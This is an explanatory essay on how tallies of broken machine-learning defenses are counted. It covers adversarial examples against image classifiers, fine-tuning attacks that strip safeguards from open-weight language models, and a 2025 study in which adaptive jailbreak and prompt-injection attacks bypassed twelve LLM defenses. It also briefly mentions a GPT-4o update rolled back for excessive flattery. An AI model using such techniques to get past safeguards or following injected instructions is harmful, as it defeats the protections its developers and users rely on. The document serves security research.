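# When a machine-learning defense counts as broken if it only raises the attacker's cost

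## What a tally of broken defenses counts

In machine-learning security, a defense is a change to a model, or to the system around it, that its designers intend to stop a stated kind of attack. Researchers have been publishing defenses for more than a decade, and other researchers have been breaking them. Occasionally someone attacks a batch of defenses and reports how many were broken. These counts are hard to interpret because many attacks succeed only in part. An attack might fool the model on only half of the inputs, or get past the defense but need far more computing than usual. The total can change a good deal depending on whether such partial successes are counted as breaks.

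Most of the results come from research on either image classifiers and the doctored pictures that fool them, or language models whose parameters anyone can download and alter.

### Attacks on inputs

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a machine-learning system produce a wrong output. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) makes this definition more precise. The attacker alters a picture x into x′, which counts as an adversarial example if the classifier gets it wrong and the distance D(x, x′) between the two pictures is at most some small number ε. D is often the largest change to any single pixel. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested several defenses at ε = 0.031, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. That is about 8 levels on a scale of 256, and the two pictures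 look the same to a person.

The limit ε is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows, and can change or spend. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defense itself, because without one nobody can show that the defense's claim is false. The usual assumption is that the attacker knows how the defense works and, in the white-box setting, also has the model's parameters. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of a particular defense. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without an adaptive attack to be of little value, because existing attacks are tuned to older defenses and may fail against a new one for reasons unrelated to its strength. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does, so calling a defense unbroken means only that no attack has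 broken it so far.

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test pictures correctly, but only 540 after an attacker alters the pictures within the allowed limit. Its ordinary accuracy is 90 percent, and its robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still labels correctly under attack, is 54 percent. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the forbidden outcome, can reasonably be calculated in two ways. The attack flipped 360 of the 900 pictures that the classifier originally had right, or 40 percent. Of all 1,000 pictures, 460 now have a wrong label, or 46 percent. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers require the classifier to have labeled the original picture correctly and some do not.

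In a tally that compares results with claims, whether a defense counts as broken depends on the claims made for it. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard of defenses for image classifiers, at one point had a method from March 2021 in first place with 92.23 percent ordinary accuracy and 66.56 percent robust accuracy, meaning that it misclassified about a third of the test images under attack. The tally would still count that defense as unbroken, because the 66.56 percent came from its developers' own evaluation.

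### Attacks on weights

The parameters of a language model, also called its weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download. The training data and training code usually stay private. A developer can't take back the weights after releasing them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models to show this. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It has no way to recall copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month. Whoever runs an open-weight model can also switch off any filters outside it, so lasting protection has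 to be in the weights, which an attacker can also change.

The usual way to change a model's weights is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. One fine-tuning step is one update of the weights on one batch of examples. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) trained on 9,000 harmful examples in batches of eight and went through the set three times, for a total of 3,375 steps. Tampering includes fine-tuning and other changes to a model's weights or to its internal activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. A defense on released weights is usually called a safeguard, and its tamper resistance is how well it survives such changes.

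Many safeguards train the model to refuse harmful requests, which leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Unlearning trains the model to lose specific knowledge, so that less is available to someone who removes the refusals. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024)1introduced a set of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry to measure whether unlearning has worked. The biosecurity questions are called WMDP-Bio. All the questions test knowledge that is close to the dangerous material or comes before it, so that publishing them would not give the material away. Guessing scores 25 percent. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but that a high score does not prove a model dangerous, since it may be unable to put the facts together into a working sequence. WMDP-Bio is therefore a proxy. A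 good unlearning method lowers the score towards 25 percent without reducing general ability, and a tampering attack tries to raise it again.

According to Casper and colleagues, an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a practical safeguard can only make the work burdensome. This is a reason to describe such a safeguard by the number of steps it withstands. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) had already built that idea into a pair of definitions. Let f be a measure of harmfulness, φ the highest level the defender will tolerate, and M(t) the model after t steps of harmful training. The safeguard has strong resistance if f(M(t)) ≤ φ for every t, so that even an attacker with unlimited steps would fail. It has weak resistance if the attacker needs at least some stated number of steps to get past φ. The defender then hopes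 that this number exceeds the attack budget, the most steps the attacker can run.

A safeguard can raise an attacker's cost only up to the cost of training a model without one. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker with a limit such as 500 steps. It excludes attackers willing to spend a significant fraction of the original training cost, since they could train their own model with no safeguard. It calls a safeguard tamper-resistant if its safety score stays high after a broad range of strong attacks within such limits.

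Steps are easy to set and count, but they are an imprecise unit even before anyone converts them into compute or money, because the number of examples per step varies with batch size. Casper and colleagues report that designers of safeguards often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, whereas outside tests found that the best safeguards withstood several hundred steps. The discrepancy may be large, but 10,000 examples make only about 156 steps in batches of 64, compared with 1,250 in batches of eight. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) relays the same observation but gives both figures in steps.

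### The base rate

The base rate of broken defenses is a fraction:

base rate = (defenses in the set that count as broken) ÷ (all defenses in the set)

Anyone tallying broken defenses has to decide which results count as breaks. Zloczower and colleagues built six safeguards into each of four open-weight models and attacked every combination at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.) An automated judge scored the models' answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the harmful request. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful after the attack than at release, so the break rate is 100 percent if any loss of protection counts as a break.

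The increases, though, ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. With a safeguard called VAA, the model Zephyr's score never rose above 0.069 in three runs, so a rule that requires a final score of at least 0.1 would count at most 69 runs as broken. The number of broken defenses also depends on how results from different models are combined. At the highest learning rate, another model, Llama-3.1, ended about as harmful with VAA as without a defense. All six safeguards count as broken if failure on one model is enough, but at most five do if a safeguard has to fail on every model.

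An attack that removes a model's safeguards can also damage its general ability. Hossain and colleagues count a model as successfully tampered with only if it complies with more harmful requests and keeps most of its general ability. In their main results, they allow a relative drop of at most 10 percent on a knowledge test. In one of Zloczower and colleagues' runs, on Zephyr with a safeguard called CTRAP, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while ability fell from 0.574 to 0.501, a relative drop of nearly 13 percent. They used different tests of ability, so the limit does not carry over exactly, but the safeguard would count as broken in that run under a 15 percent limit and not under a 10 percent limit.

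The denominator also needs a rule. Athalye and colleagues reported six complete breaks and one partial break among nine papers from a 2018 conference, but they reached nine by excluding three papers and including one whose method its authors had not proposed as a defense. A larger problem is that nobody attacks most published defenses as carefully. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that one paper re-evaluated earlier defenses for every ten that proposed defenses. One re-evaluation may cover several defenses, so this ratio is not the share of defenses retested, but it does suggest that many have not been. Suppose researchers have published 100 defenses, retested 10 and broken 8. The base rate is 80 percent of the retested defenses and 8 percent of the published ones. If researchers tested all 100, the share broken could be anywhere between 8 and 98 percent, and the ten are a poor guide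 to the other ninety if the testers picked them because their claims looked weak.

Some tests also stop too early to show whether a defense would eventually break. VAA on Zephyr held for 3,375 steps, and Zloczower and colleagues say they cannot tell whether it would hold for longer. Statisticians call such an observation censored because the experiment ended before the event occurred. We know only that breaking the defense would take more steps than were tried. Listing it as "unbroken" is fair as long as the number of steps is listed too.

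### Five kinds of partial result

An attack may succeed against a defense but need more compute than it would have needed without it. For example, an attacker might need 50 fine-tuning steps to strip the refusals from an ordinary model and 2,000 to strip them from the safeguarded version. Researchers who work on image classifiers give this sort of protection little credit. Athalye and colleagues write that a defense that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. Carlini and colleagues see few reasonable threat models in which an attacker can run 100 iterations but not 1,000. Designers of safeguards for open-weight models cannot easily adopt this view in full, because weak resistance means only that an attack takes more compute.

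A defense may instead require the attacker to have more data. Fifty sample texts restore the knowledge missing from an ordinary unlearned model, while a better-protected one needs 50,000. Compute and data often rise together, but an attacker can increase compute alone, as Zloczower and colleagues did by running more steps on the same 9,000 examples. Anyone can rent more computing, but specialized text may be hard to find or write. Still, Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether the need for data meaningfully hinders attackers.

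Sometimes a defense works, but less well than claimed. For example, a paper might report 80 percent robust accuracy, and an adaptive attack within the same limits might reduce it to 45 percent, where an undefended classifier would score zero. Carlini and colleagues say that later papers should then cite the lower figure, because the original was wrong. This corrects the record but doesn't settle whether the defense counts as broken.

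An attack may also succeed on only some inputs, as when a prompt gets a chatbot to answer 30 of 100 forbidden questions and fails on the other 70 however often the attacker repeats it. This overlaps with the weaker guarantee, since a model with a robust accuracy of 45 percent still classifies 45 percent of inputs correctly under attack. But a weaker guarantee is judged against the defense's claim, which can be modest, while partial success is judged against success on all inputs, whatever the claim. How much the 30 answers matter depends on the questions, and the 70 refusals provide little reassurance if a single answer would do serious harm.

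Finally, the attack may work only outside the claimed threat model. For example, a classifier that its designers say will withstand changes of up to 0.031 per pixel may fail when someone rotates the picture. Carlini and colleagues call such findings important and useful, but hold that such a result "is not a break of the defense", because the designers never claimed to prevent it. This seems right as a rule for judging authors, but less obviously right for a company choosing what to deploy, since its attackers are free to rotate pictures. With released weights, the distinction is even less clear, because the attacker picks the budget after the designer has made the claim. If a designer tests a safeguard for 500 steps and it fails at 5,000, the failure is outside the threat model, but it also shows that an attacker can break the safeguard with more compute.

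A tally can help check whether researchers evaluate their own defenses properly, and it can help a developer decide whether to release a model's weights. Which of these five results should count as breaks for each purpose?

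## The 2017 and 2018 tallies of image-classifier defenses

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner worked on two early tallies, from 2017 and 2018, which reported that most or all of the defenses they covered had failed. Each tally included at least one defense that failed only in part, and at least one passage in each paper counts that partial failure as a break.

Both tallies are dated, covering defenses from 2017 and early 2018 for small classifiers, mostly trained on tiny images. But later papers still repeat the totals, and the original papers give enough detail to see how each result was counted.

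### Ten ways of detecting an adversarial example

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten methods that other researchers had proposed in seven papers over the previous year. Most of the ten were designed to detect and reject adversarial images, because attempts to classify such images correctly had gone badly. Carlini and Wagner tested the methods against an attacker who didn't know the detector was there and one who knew all its parameters. Where those tests were inconclusive, they added an attacker who knew how the detector was trained but not its parameters.

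They set a strict condition for a successful attack. The detector could raise false alarms on up to half of the genuine pictures, and the attack succeeded only if the detector still caught no more than half of the adversarial ones, which is no better than a coin toss. A usable detector would need a false-alarm rate well below 1 percent, and a real attacker might be satisfied with getting a few pictures through.

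They did not limit how far the attacker could change a picture. Their attack looks for the smallest change that works, and they report its average size as a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An attack with no limit should nearly always succeed eventually, so its success rate is not very informative. A detector can still help by forcing the attacker to make larger changes, which people might notice. Its benefit is therefore measured by how much more distortion the attack needs than it does against an unprotected classifier.

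Five of the ten methods made attacks no harder on either MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. Three of these five relied on principal components, the combinations of pixels along which pictures vary most. One of the three had seemed to work because MNIST digits have blank borders, which existing attacks tended to disturb, and it detected nothing on CIFAR-10. For another, the result depends on the baseline. Keeping only 25 of 784 components made a simple network almost three times as hard to fool. But nearly any undefended convolutional network, the standard type for images, was even harder to fool, and Carlini and Wagner used a convolutional network as their baseline. Counting this method among the five seems fair, since it added nothing when they tried it on a convolutional network.

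Three more methods used a neural network, or an extra output of the classifier, as the detector, and they raised the distortion by 8 to 34 percent. The largest increase, from an average of 0.169 to 0.227 on CIFAR-10, came from a detector attached to the classifier's inner layers. People still could not tell the altered photographs from the originals, and Carlini and Wagner consider that detector completely defeated. Kernel density estimation, which checks how far an image is from the distribution of genuine ones, raised the distortion by 85 percent on MNIST and not at all on CIFAR-10.

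The method that held up best uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and flags a picture if the network's answers vary between runs. Attacks on it succeeded 98 percent of the time, but on MNIST the average distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the point at which people would notice. On CIFAR-10 the changes were still invisible, although the average distortion rose to 1.1. This is about five times the baseline according to the main text, but the summary table gives an increase of only 95 percent.

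Carlini and Wagner describe dropout as the only defense they tested that is "not completely broken", but they write in their abstract that attackers can defeat all ten defenses, and in a table caption that they break all ten. These statements are consistent if a detector counts as broken once an informed attacker can get past it with invisible changes to CIFAR-10 photographs. They never state this rule, but their conclusion comes close to it. The rule is reasonable because distortion matters only to the extent that someone might notice it, and a change five times as large as an invisible one may still be invisible. However, it ignores the MNIST result, and anyone recording partial breaks would have to list dropout separately.

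The count of all ten also assumes that the attacker knows the defense. Against an attacker unaware of the detector, six of the ten methods did much worse than their designers believed, but Carlini and Wagner do not call those six completely broken on that evidence. One of the ten blurs each picture before classifying it. An attacker unaware of the blurring had to triple the distortion for the attack to survive it, whereas an attacker who knew about it needed no extra distortion.

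### How nine papers got into the 2018 count

Athalye and colleagues chose their targets by a rule that anyone could check. They took the defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, and kept those whose authors claimed to withstand a white-box attacker. This rule guards against singling out defenses that look weak, though the conference's reviewers had already selected which papers to accept.

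The rule excluded three papers. Two, by Raghunathan and colleagues and by Sinha and colleagues, came with mathematical guarantees. If such a proof is correct, no attack within the stated limit can do more damage than the proof allows, so no experiment could refute it. The third, by Tramèr and colleagues, claimed protection only against attackers without the model's parameters, so a white-box attack would have fallen outside its threat model. Excluding these papers makes sense if the aim is to find out whether designers test their defenses properly. It is less helpful for estimating what share of that year's accepted defenses failed, because the two with proofs were probably the least likely to fail.

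Ma and colleagues had proposed local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure based on the distances from a picture to its nearest neighbors, as a way to study adversarial examples. It was the only method not proposed as a defense, but they had argued that it was hard to evade and had failed to evade it themselves. Athalye and colleagues included it because readers would wonder whether it could serve as a defense. They did not try to fool the detector based on this measure, but it still passed 97 percent of the adversarial pictures as genuine, compared with 98 percent of the unaltered ones.

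### Claimed and final accuracy

Most attacks on classifiers follow the gradient, which measures how the classifier's error changes when each pixel changes slightly. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine methods made the gradient useless without making the classifier much harder to fool. Some contained a step with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some ran such a long chain of computations that the gradient became too small or too large to use. They call this effect obfuscated gradients. It made the designers' own attacks fail, so the classifiers looked robust.

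The table below lists all nine. The claimed figures are those Athalye and colleagues attribute to each paper, and they give none for two methods. A limit marked E is a Euclidean distance scaled for picture size. The other limits are the largest change allowed to any single pixel.

| Method | What it does | Limit | Claimed robust accuracy | After the 2018 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Recodes each pixel value as a string of ones and zeros | 0.031 | 50% alone, 80% with adversarial training | 0% alone, 30% with adversarial training |
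| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the picture | 0.01 (E) | Over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Measures distances to neighboring pictures | 0.031 | None as a defense | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomly switches off units in the network | 0.031 | No figure given | 0% |
| Randomization | Randomly resizes and pads the picture | 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Shifts the picture towards one that a generative model rates as likely | 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
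| Defense-GAN | Replaces the picture with the closest one that a generator can produce | 0.005 (E) | 70% to over 95%, depending on the model | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains the classifier on adversarial examples | 0.031 | No figure given | 47%, claim upheld |
| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains the classifier to give similar outputs for clean and altered pictures | 0.015 | 16% | 16%, claim upheld |

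These rows do not all measure the same thing. The tests of input transformations and randomization used 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label chosen at random. In the other tests, any wrong label counted. That would have been too easy on ImageNet, where an attacker could succeed with a trivial error such as getting a German shepherd labeled as a Doberman. Defense-GAN was tested only on handwritten digits, the easiest of the three datasets to defend. The 32.8 percent for randomization covers only pictures that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack.

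Random defenses can give the same picture a different label each time, which makes it less clear when an attack has succeeded. Athalye and colleagues tried a rule that favors the defender, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier is wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy still fell to 0 percent for randomization and below 10 percent for stochastic activation pruning.

Four of the methods (thermometer encoding, input transformations, randomization and PixelDefend) were also proposed for use in combination with adversarial training, but the summary table in the 2018 paper gives results for each method alone. PixelDefend alone is 9 percent accurate under attack. Combined with adversarial training, it gets about half of the pictures right, which is no better than adversarial training by itself. A "complete" break in this tally therefore describes only the new component, and the remaining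 accuracy need not be zero.

Thermometer encoding made an adversarially trained classifier easier to fool. Its designers reported 80 percent accuracy under attack for the combination, and the new attack reduced this to 30 percent. That is still real protection, since an undefended classifier would score about zero, but adversarial training without the encoding reaches 47 percent at the same limit. The combination did worse because its designers had trained it against a comparatively weak attack. Their own paper contained a warning sign. Adversarial examples made for a different model cut accuracy to 67 percent, while the white-box attack, which should have been at least as strong, left it at 80.

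Cascade adversarial training, by contrast, counts as unbroken because Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its claimed accuracy. But that accuracy was only 16 percent when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.015, a limit at which ordinary adversarial training scores over 70 percent. Athalye and colleagues attributed the low claim to good testing, since the defense's designers had run a strong attack on it and reported the result. Someone choosing by the tally would wrongly prefer cascade adversarial training to thermometer encoding with adversarial training, which counts as broken but still classifies 30 percent of images correctly when the attacker may change each pixel twice as much.

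Athalye and colleagues also have reservations about the row for ordinary adversarial training. They found no fault with its evaluation, but they note that other researchers had found it hard to use at the scale of ImageNet. They also note that training only against attacks that limit how much each pixel can change gives limited protection when the attacker's changes are measured another way.

Defense-GAN is the only defense that was partially broken. It uses a generator, a network trained to produce pictures like those in the training set. The defense then classifies the generator's closest match to the picture it receives, which is meant to remove whatever the attacker added. When its designers attacked it with no limit on distortion, they fooled the strongest version less than 5 percent of the time and the weakest 30 percent. Those rates are suspiciously low for an attack with no limit,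 and they suggest that the attack got stuck.

Athalye and colleagues tested the idea behind Defense-GAN separately from the program. To test the idea, they assumed that the system always finds the closest picture its generator can produce, and checked whether the generator could itself produce adversarial examples. It could every time, with about 1.46 times the distortion needed to fool an undefended classifier. Each example took under a minute to find, and they gave the defense no credit for that delay. They concluded that the idea gives no protection.

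The program was harder to fool than the idea behind it, because its search for the closest picture is imperfect and tends to shift an adversarial example away from the point where it works. The attack that always worked in theory therefore did not succeed against the program. Another attack succeeded 45 percent of the time, which left the accuracy at 55 percent, the highest final accuracy of the nine, although on the easiest dataset. (A passage in the appendix rounds the attack's success rate to 50 percent.)

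The protection that remained came from a flaw in the search, so the defense is broken as an idea, even though someone running the program in 2018 had some protection. They had little reason to expect it to last, because the 45 percent was only what one attack had achieved. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), an attack in later work called the Robust Manifold Defense did break Defense-GAN. A tally compiled today could drop the word "partially" on that evidence, but not on the evidence of the 2018 paper alone.

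*Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Carlini, 2020) corrected the entry for that defense. Carlini reported that he had made a mistake when he rebuilt the defense for the 2018 tests, and that the original attack no longer worked once he fixed it. A slightly adapted attack then reduced accuracy to 0.1 percent, so the defense still counts as broken, but for two years the evidence for this came from a faulty copy. He found the error only because both teams had released their code. There may be other mistakes like it, since seven of the ten detection methods from 2017 had no released code and Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them.

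### How "partially" dropped out

In the abstract of the final version, Athalye and colleagues write that their attacks get around six defenses completely and one partially. In the conclusion they write that they circumvented seven of the nine. "Circumvent" can cover an attack that works 45 percent of the time, so the conclusion isn't false, but anyone who reads only the conclusion would not learn that one result was partial.

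They seem to have added the qualification late. An earlier version covered eight papers, leaving out cascade adversarial training, and they claimed in its abstract to have circumvented all seven defenses that relied on obfuscated gradients. The results table in that version lists Defense-GAN's accuracy as 0 percent. That figure presumably comes from the test of the idea, whereas the attack on the actual program left accuracy at 55 percent. They may have revised the abstract and the table more carefully than the conclusion.

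*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) again omits the qualification on the 2018 count. It summarizes the 2018 paper as showing that seven of nine defenses accepted at ICLR relied on obfuscated gradients, and reports that the attacks "circumvented all seven". It also reports that adaptive attackers could evade all ten of the 2017 detectors, and doesn't mention dropout. These omissions are minor, since the summary is a short history in an appendix and the paper's argument doesn't depend on Defense-GAN. But someone who calculated a base rate from summaries like this one would count seven full breaks, while the 2018 paper reports six full breaks and one partial break.

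The summary also leaves out part of the denominator. It doesn't mention that Athalye and colleagues had set aside three other accepted papers, or that one of the nine was never meant as a defense. "All seven" also sounds as if every method in a sample failed, but the seven are the methods that shared the weakness the attacks were built to exploit. The claims made for the two methods without that weakness still stood.

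One of those two, adversarial training, has lasted. Zhang and colleagues still describe it as robust in experiments, but say it scales poorly to large models, does not transfer between threat models and loses some accuracy on ordinary pictures. They see no defense that is practical, provable and scalable enough for current systems that interpret images. In their tests, attack techniques about ten years old still fooled commercial models released in early 2026.

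## The 2020 and 2025 tallies, in which every defense fell

By 2020, nearly everyone who proposed a defense for image classifiers tested it with an adaptive attack, which almost nobody did in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen of these better-tested defenses and report that they circumvented all of them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defenses for language models and report that they bypassed all of those too.

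In both papers, a defense could count as beaten while still stopping some attacks, so these results don't mean that all 25 defenses were useless. Neither team picked its defenses at random, either.

### Choosing the thirteen

Tramèr and colleagues considered only defenses accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading conferences, because independent reviewers had found those defenses sound. Each defense also had to illustrate some idea clearly. If two relied on the same idea, or seemed likely to fail in the same situations, the team chose only one. They reported on every defense they initially selected, even after some turned out to fail in similar ways. This matters because a team could also get a perfect score by leaving out the defenses it couldn't break.

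Tramèr and colleagues expected one of the thirteen defenses, asymmetrical adversarial training, to resist their attacks, and wrote that its designers "seemed to have done everything right". They were more suspicious of ME-Net, which resembled defenses that others had already broken, but its designers had tested it thoroughly. Three of the thirteen are ensembles of several classifiers. The team chose the second and third partly to see whether they would do better than the ones that had already failed.

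In this tally, a defense counted as circumvented if an attack pushed its accuracy well below the published claim, even if not to zero, because the aim was to show that the designers' own tests had been too weak. The team also stayed within each defense's own threat model.

The individual results are better supported than those in the earlier tallies. The designers of all thirteen defenses had released their code or supplied it on request, unlike most designers of the 2017 detectors. Tramèr and colleagues also contacted the designers before publishing. Twelve of the thirteen groups confirmed that the new results were accurate, and the other did not reply.

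The 2020 paper says that nearly all of the thirteen evaluations included an adaptive attack, and its case studies describe three papers without an explicit one. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) instead says that all thirteen came with an adaptive attack. The tally is therefore slightly weaker evidence of the failure of adaptive testing than the later summary implies.

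### Thirteen broken claims

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with each pixel allowed to change by about 0.031, unless otherwise noted. "AT" stands for adversarial training. The last column compares the final figure with the baseline or, where the paper gives none, with the roughly zero score expected from an undefended classifier. Tramèr and colleagues did not grade the defenses this way.

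| Defense | What it does | Claimed | After the 2020 attacks | Baseline | Benefit left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | Keeps only the strongest signals in each layer | 13.1% alone, 50.0% with AT | 0% alone, 0.16% with AT | AT alone: over 40% | None |
| The Odds Are Odd | Flags pictures whose class scores shift when noise is added | Detects 71.4% of attacks | Detects 0% | Not given | None |
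| Generative classifier | Models how pictures of each class arise | No figure given | 0%; on MNIST each attack works 90% of the time | Misreads up to 10% of unaltered MNIST digits | None |
| Sparse Fourier transform | Compresses the picture before classifying it | Over 75% with 55 pixels changed (MNIST) | Fooled by a median of 14.8 pixels | Undefended: 15 pixels | None |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Trains the network to map each class to a fixed point | 24% | Under 0.5% | Not given | Little or none |
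| Error-correcting codes | Gives each class a code spread over many classifiers | 57% | Under 5% | Not given | Little or none |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several classifiers to disagree in their errors | 48.4% (limit 0.01) | 0% (limit 0.01) | Not given | None |
| EMPIR | Takes a vote among classifiers of different numerical precision | 13.5% (limit 0.1) | 1.5% | Not given | Little or none |
| Temporal dependency | Checks a speech transcript against a transcript of part of the recording | No figure given | Fooled at a median distortion of 46 | Undefended: 41 | Little or none |
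| Mixup inference | Blends the picture with others and averages the answers | About 57% | 43.9% | Same AT model without it: 42.5% | Little or none |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture | 35% alone, 50% with AT | 15% alone, 32% with AT | AT alone: over 40% | Some when used alone |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Uses one adversarially trained detector per class | 30% and 55% for two versions | 11% and 37% | AT alone: above 37% | Some |
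| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Flags pictures by their response to noise and to a trial attack | No overall figure given | 0%, with no attack detected | Not given | None |

The two EMPIR figures in the table were measured under different limits on the attacker. EMPIR claimed 13.5 percent accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1. The new attack cut accuracy to 1.5 percent with less than a third of that allowance, so the gap between the figures understates the failure. The sparse Fourier transform claim was implausible from the start, since changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit. The Odds Are Odd ended up flagging attacked pictures less often than genuine ones.

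### Breaking a claim and removing the benefit

None of the thirteen defenses lived up to its published claim. Only eleven count as broken if an attack must remove essentially all of the protection, because ME-Net and asymmetrical adversarial training still provided some.

ME-Net's designers thought that training on damaged and reconstructed pictures would teach the classifier to rely less on small details. Tramèr and colleagues removed the reconstruction step, attacked the classifier directly and could not get its accuracy below 10 percent. They call this remarkable because the classifier's training included no adversarial examples. The idea behind ME-Net therefore seems to have been partly right, even though the claimed 35 percent was wrong. More generally, they do not claim that the techniques "hold no merit whatsoever". Some versions may improve robustness, but any claim that they do needs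 the support of a strong adaptive test.

The better version of asymmetrical adversarial training kept 37 percent accuracy under attack. Doubling the length of the attack and restarting it ten times lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and Tramèr and colleagues thought the figure was unlikely to fall much further. The defense is better than none, but worse than ordinary adversarial training, which keeps more than 37 percent.

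For k-winners-take-all, the choice of baseline matters even more. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 50 percent but an actual accuracy of 0.16 percent, while adversarial training alone reaches over 40 percent on the same type of network. ME-Net also lowered the accuracy of adversarial training, to 32 percent. The likely reason, as with thermometer encoding in 2018, is that the attack used during training was too weak. Even "no benefit" is too generous a description of such combinations, because they did worse than adversarial training alone.

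Mixup inference is harder to classify. After the attacks, the model scored 1.4 points higher with it than without it. Tramèr and colleagues stopped there because the defense is slow to run, and they thought more attempts would probably lower its score further. A count of defenses with any measured advantage would include mixup inference, but including it would be hard to justify.

The final figures also depend on the choice of attack. AutoAttack, a standard automated test, had covered four of the same thirteen defenses, and on two of them it only partly succeeded where the hand-designed attacks succeeded completely. Yao and colleagues built a tool that searches for a suitable attack automatically and tried it on 24 models, including versions of three of the thirteen defenses. One was an adversarially trained k-winners model, tested with half the usual pixel limit. When each attack had at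 most a few seconds per picture, the model kept 63.56 percent accuracy, which made it look about as robust as a good adversarially trained model. When each attack had 30 seconds, accuracy fell to 17.70 percent, and the total running time on a single graphics processor rose from 100 minutes to 38 hours.

### Twelve defenses for language models

Nasr and colleagues studied two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to produce something its developer wants it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in text that the model reads for its user, such as an email, so that the model acts against the user's wishes. Most defenses against either kind had passed tests using fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose attacks not adapted to the defense.

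Nasr and colleagues used several automated attacks and held a contest with more than 500 participants. Many of the tests ran on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an AI agent handles messages, files and travel bookings. They took 80 scenarios from it, each with a job for the agent and a goal for the attacker, and gave the automated search up to 800 tries at each. The attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one try worked.

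The earlier rates below for MetaSecAlign and Data Sentinel are their designers' results. For the seven other defenses tested on AgentDojo, the team got the earlier rates by running a fixed attack themselves, on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or, for MELON, on Meta's Llama 3.3. They used the same models for the later rates of those seven.

| Defense | What it does | Earlier success rate | Success rate in 2025 |
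|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized instruction meant to block harmful answers | Not given | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against known jailbreaks | Not given | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions inside data | Not given | 100% |
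| MetaSecAlign | Trains a model for agents to resist injections | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Uses a separate classifier to flag injections | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Uses a separate classifier to flag injections | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate classifier to flag injections | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filters text with a commercial Google product | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a second model from a secret task | Almost no missed attacks | Bypassed in every case, with over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
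| MELON | Runs the agent twice with different requests and compares its actions | 23% | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the defense |

Nasr and colleagues say that most of the defenses were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The table shows higher starting rates for several of them because 30 percent of the fixed attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defense at all, and Spotlighting lowered that only to 28 percent. The paper's main text mentions a rate as low as 1 percent for the two defenses that rearrange the prompt, but that figure is for Spotlighting on a model that already had MetaSecAlign's training, which by itself had cut the rate to 5 percent.

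### How much protection was left

The paper says in its introduction that the attacks broke the twelve defenses "either fully or substantially", but it sets no threshold for "substantially". It considers a defense not robust if any one adaptive attack defeats it, so PIGuard, with a 71 percent attack success rate, and Circuit Breakers, with 100 percent, each count as one broken defense.

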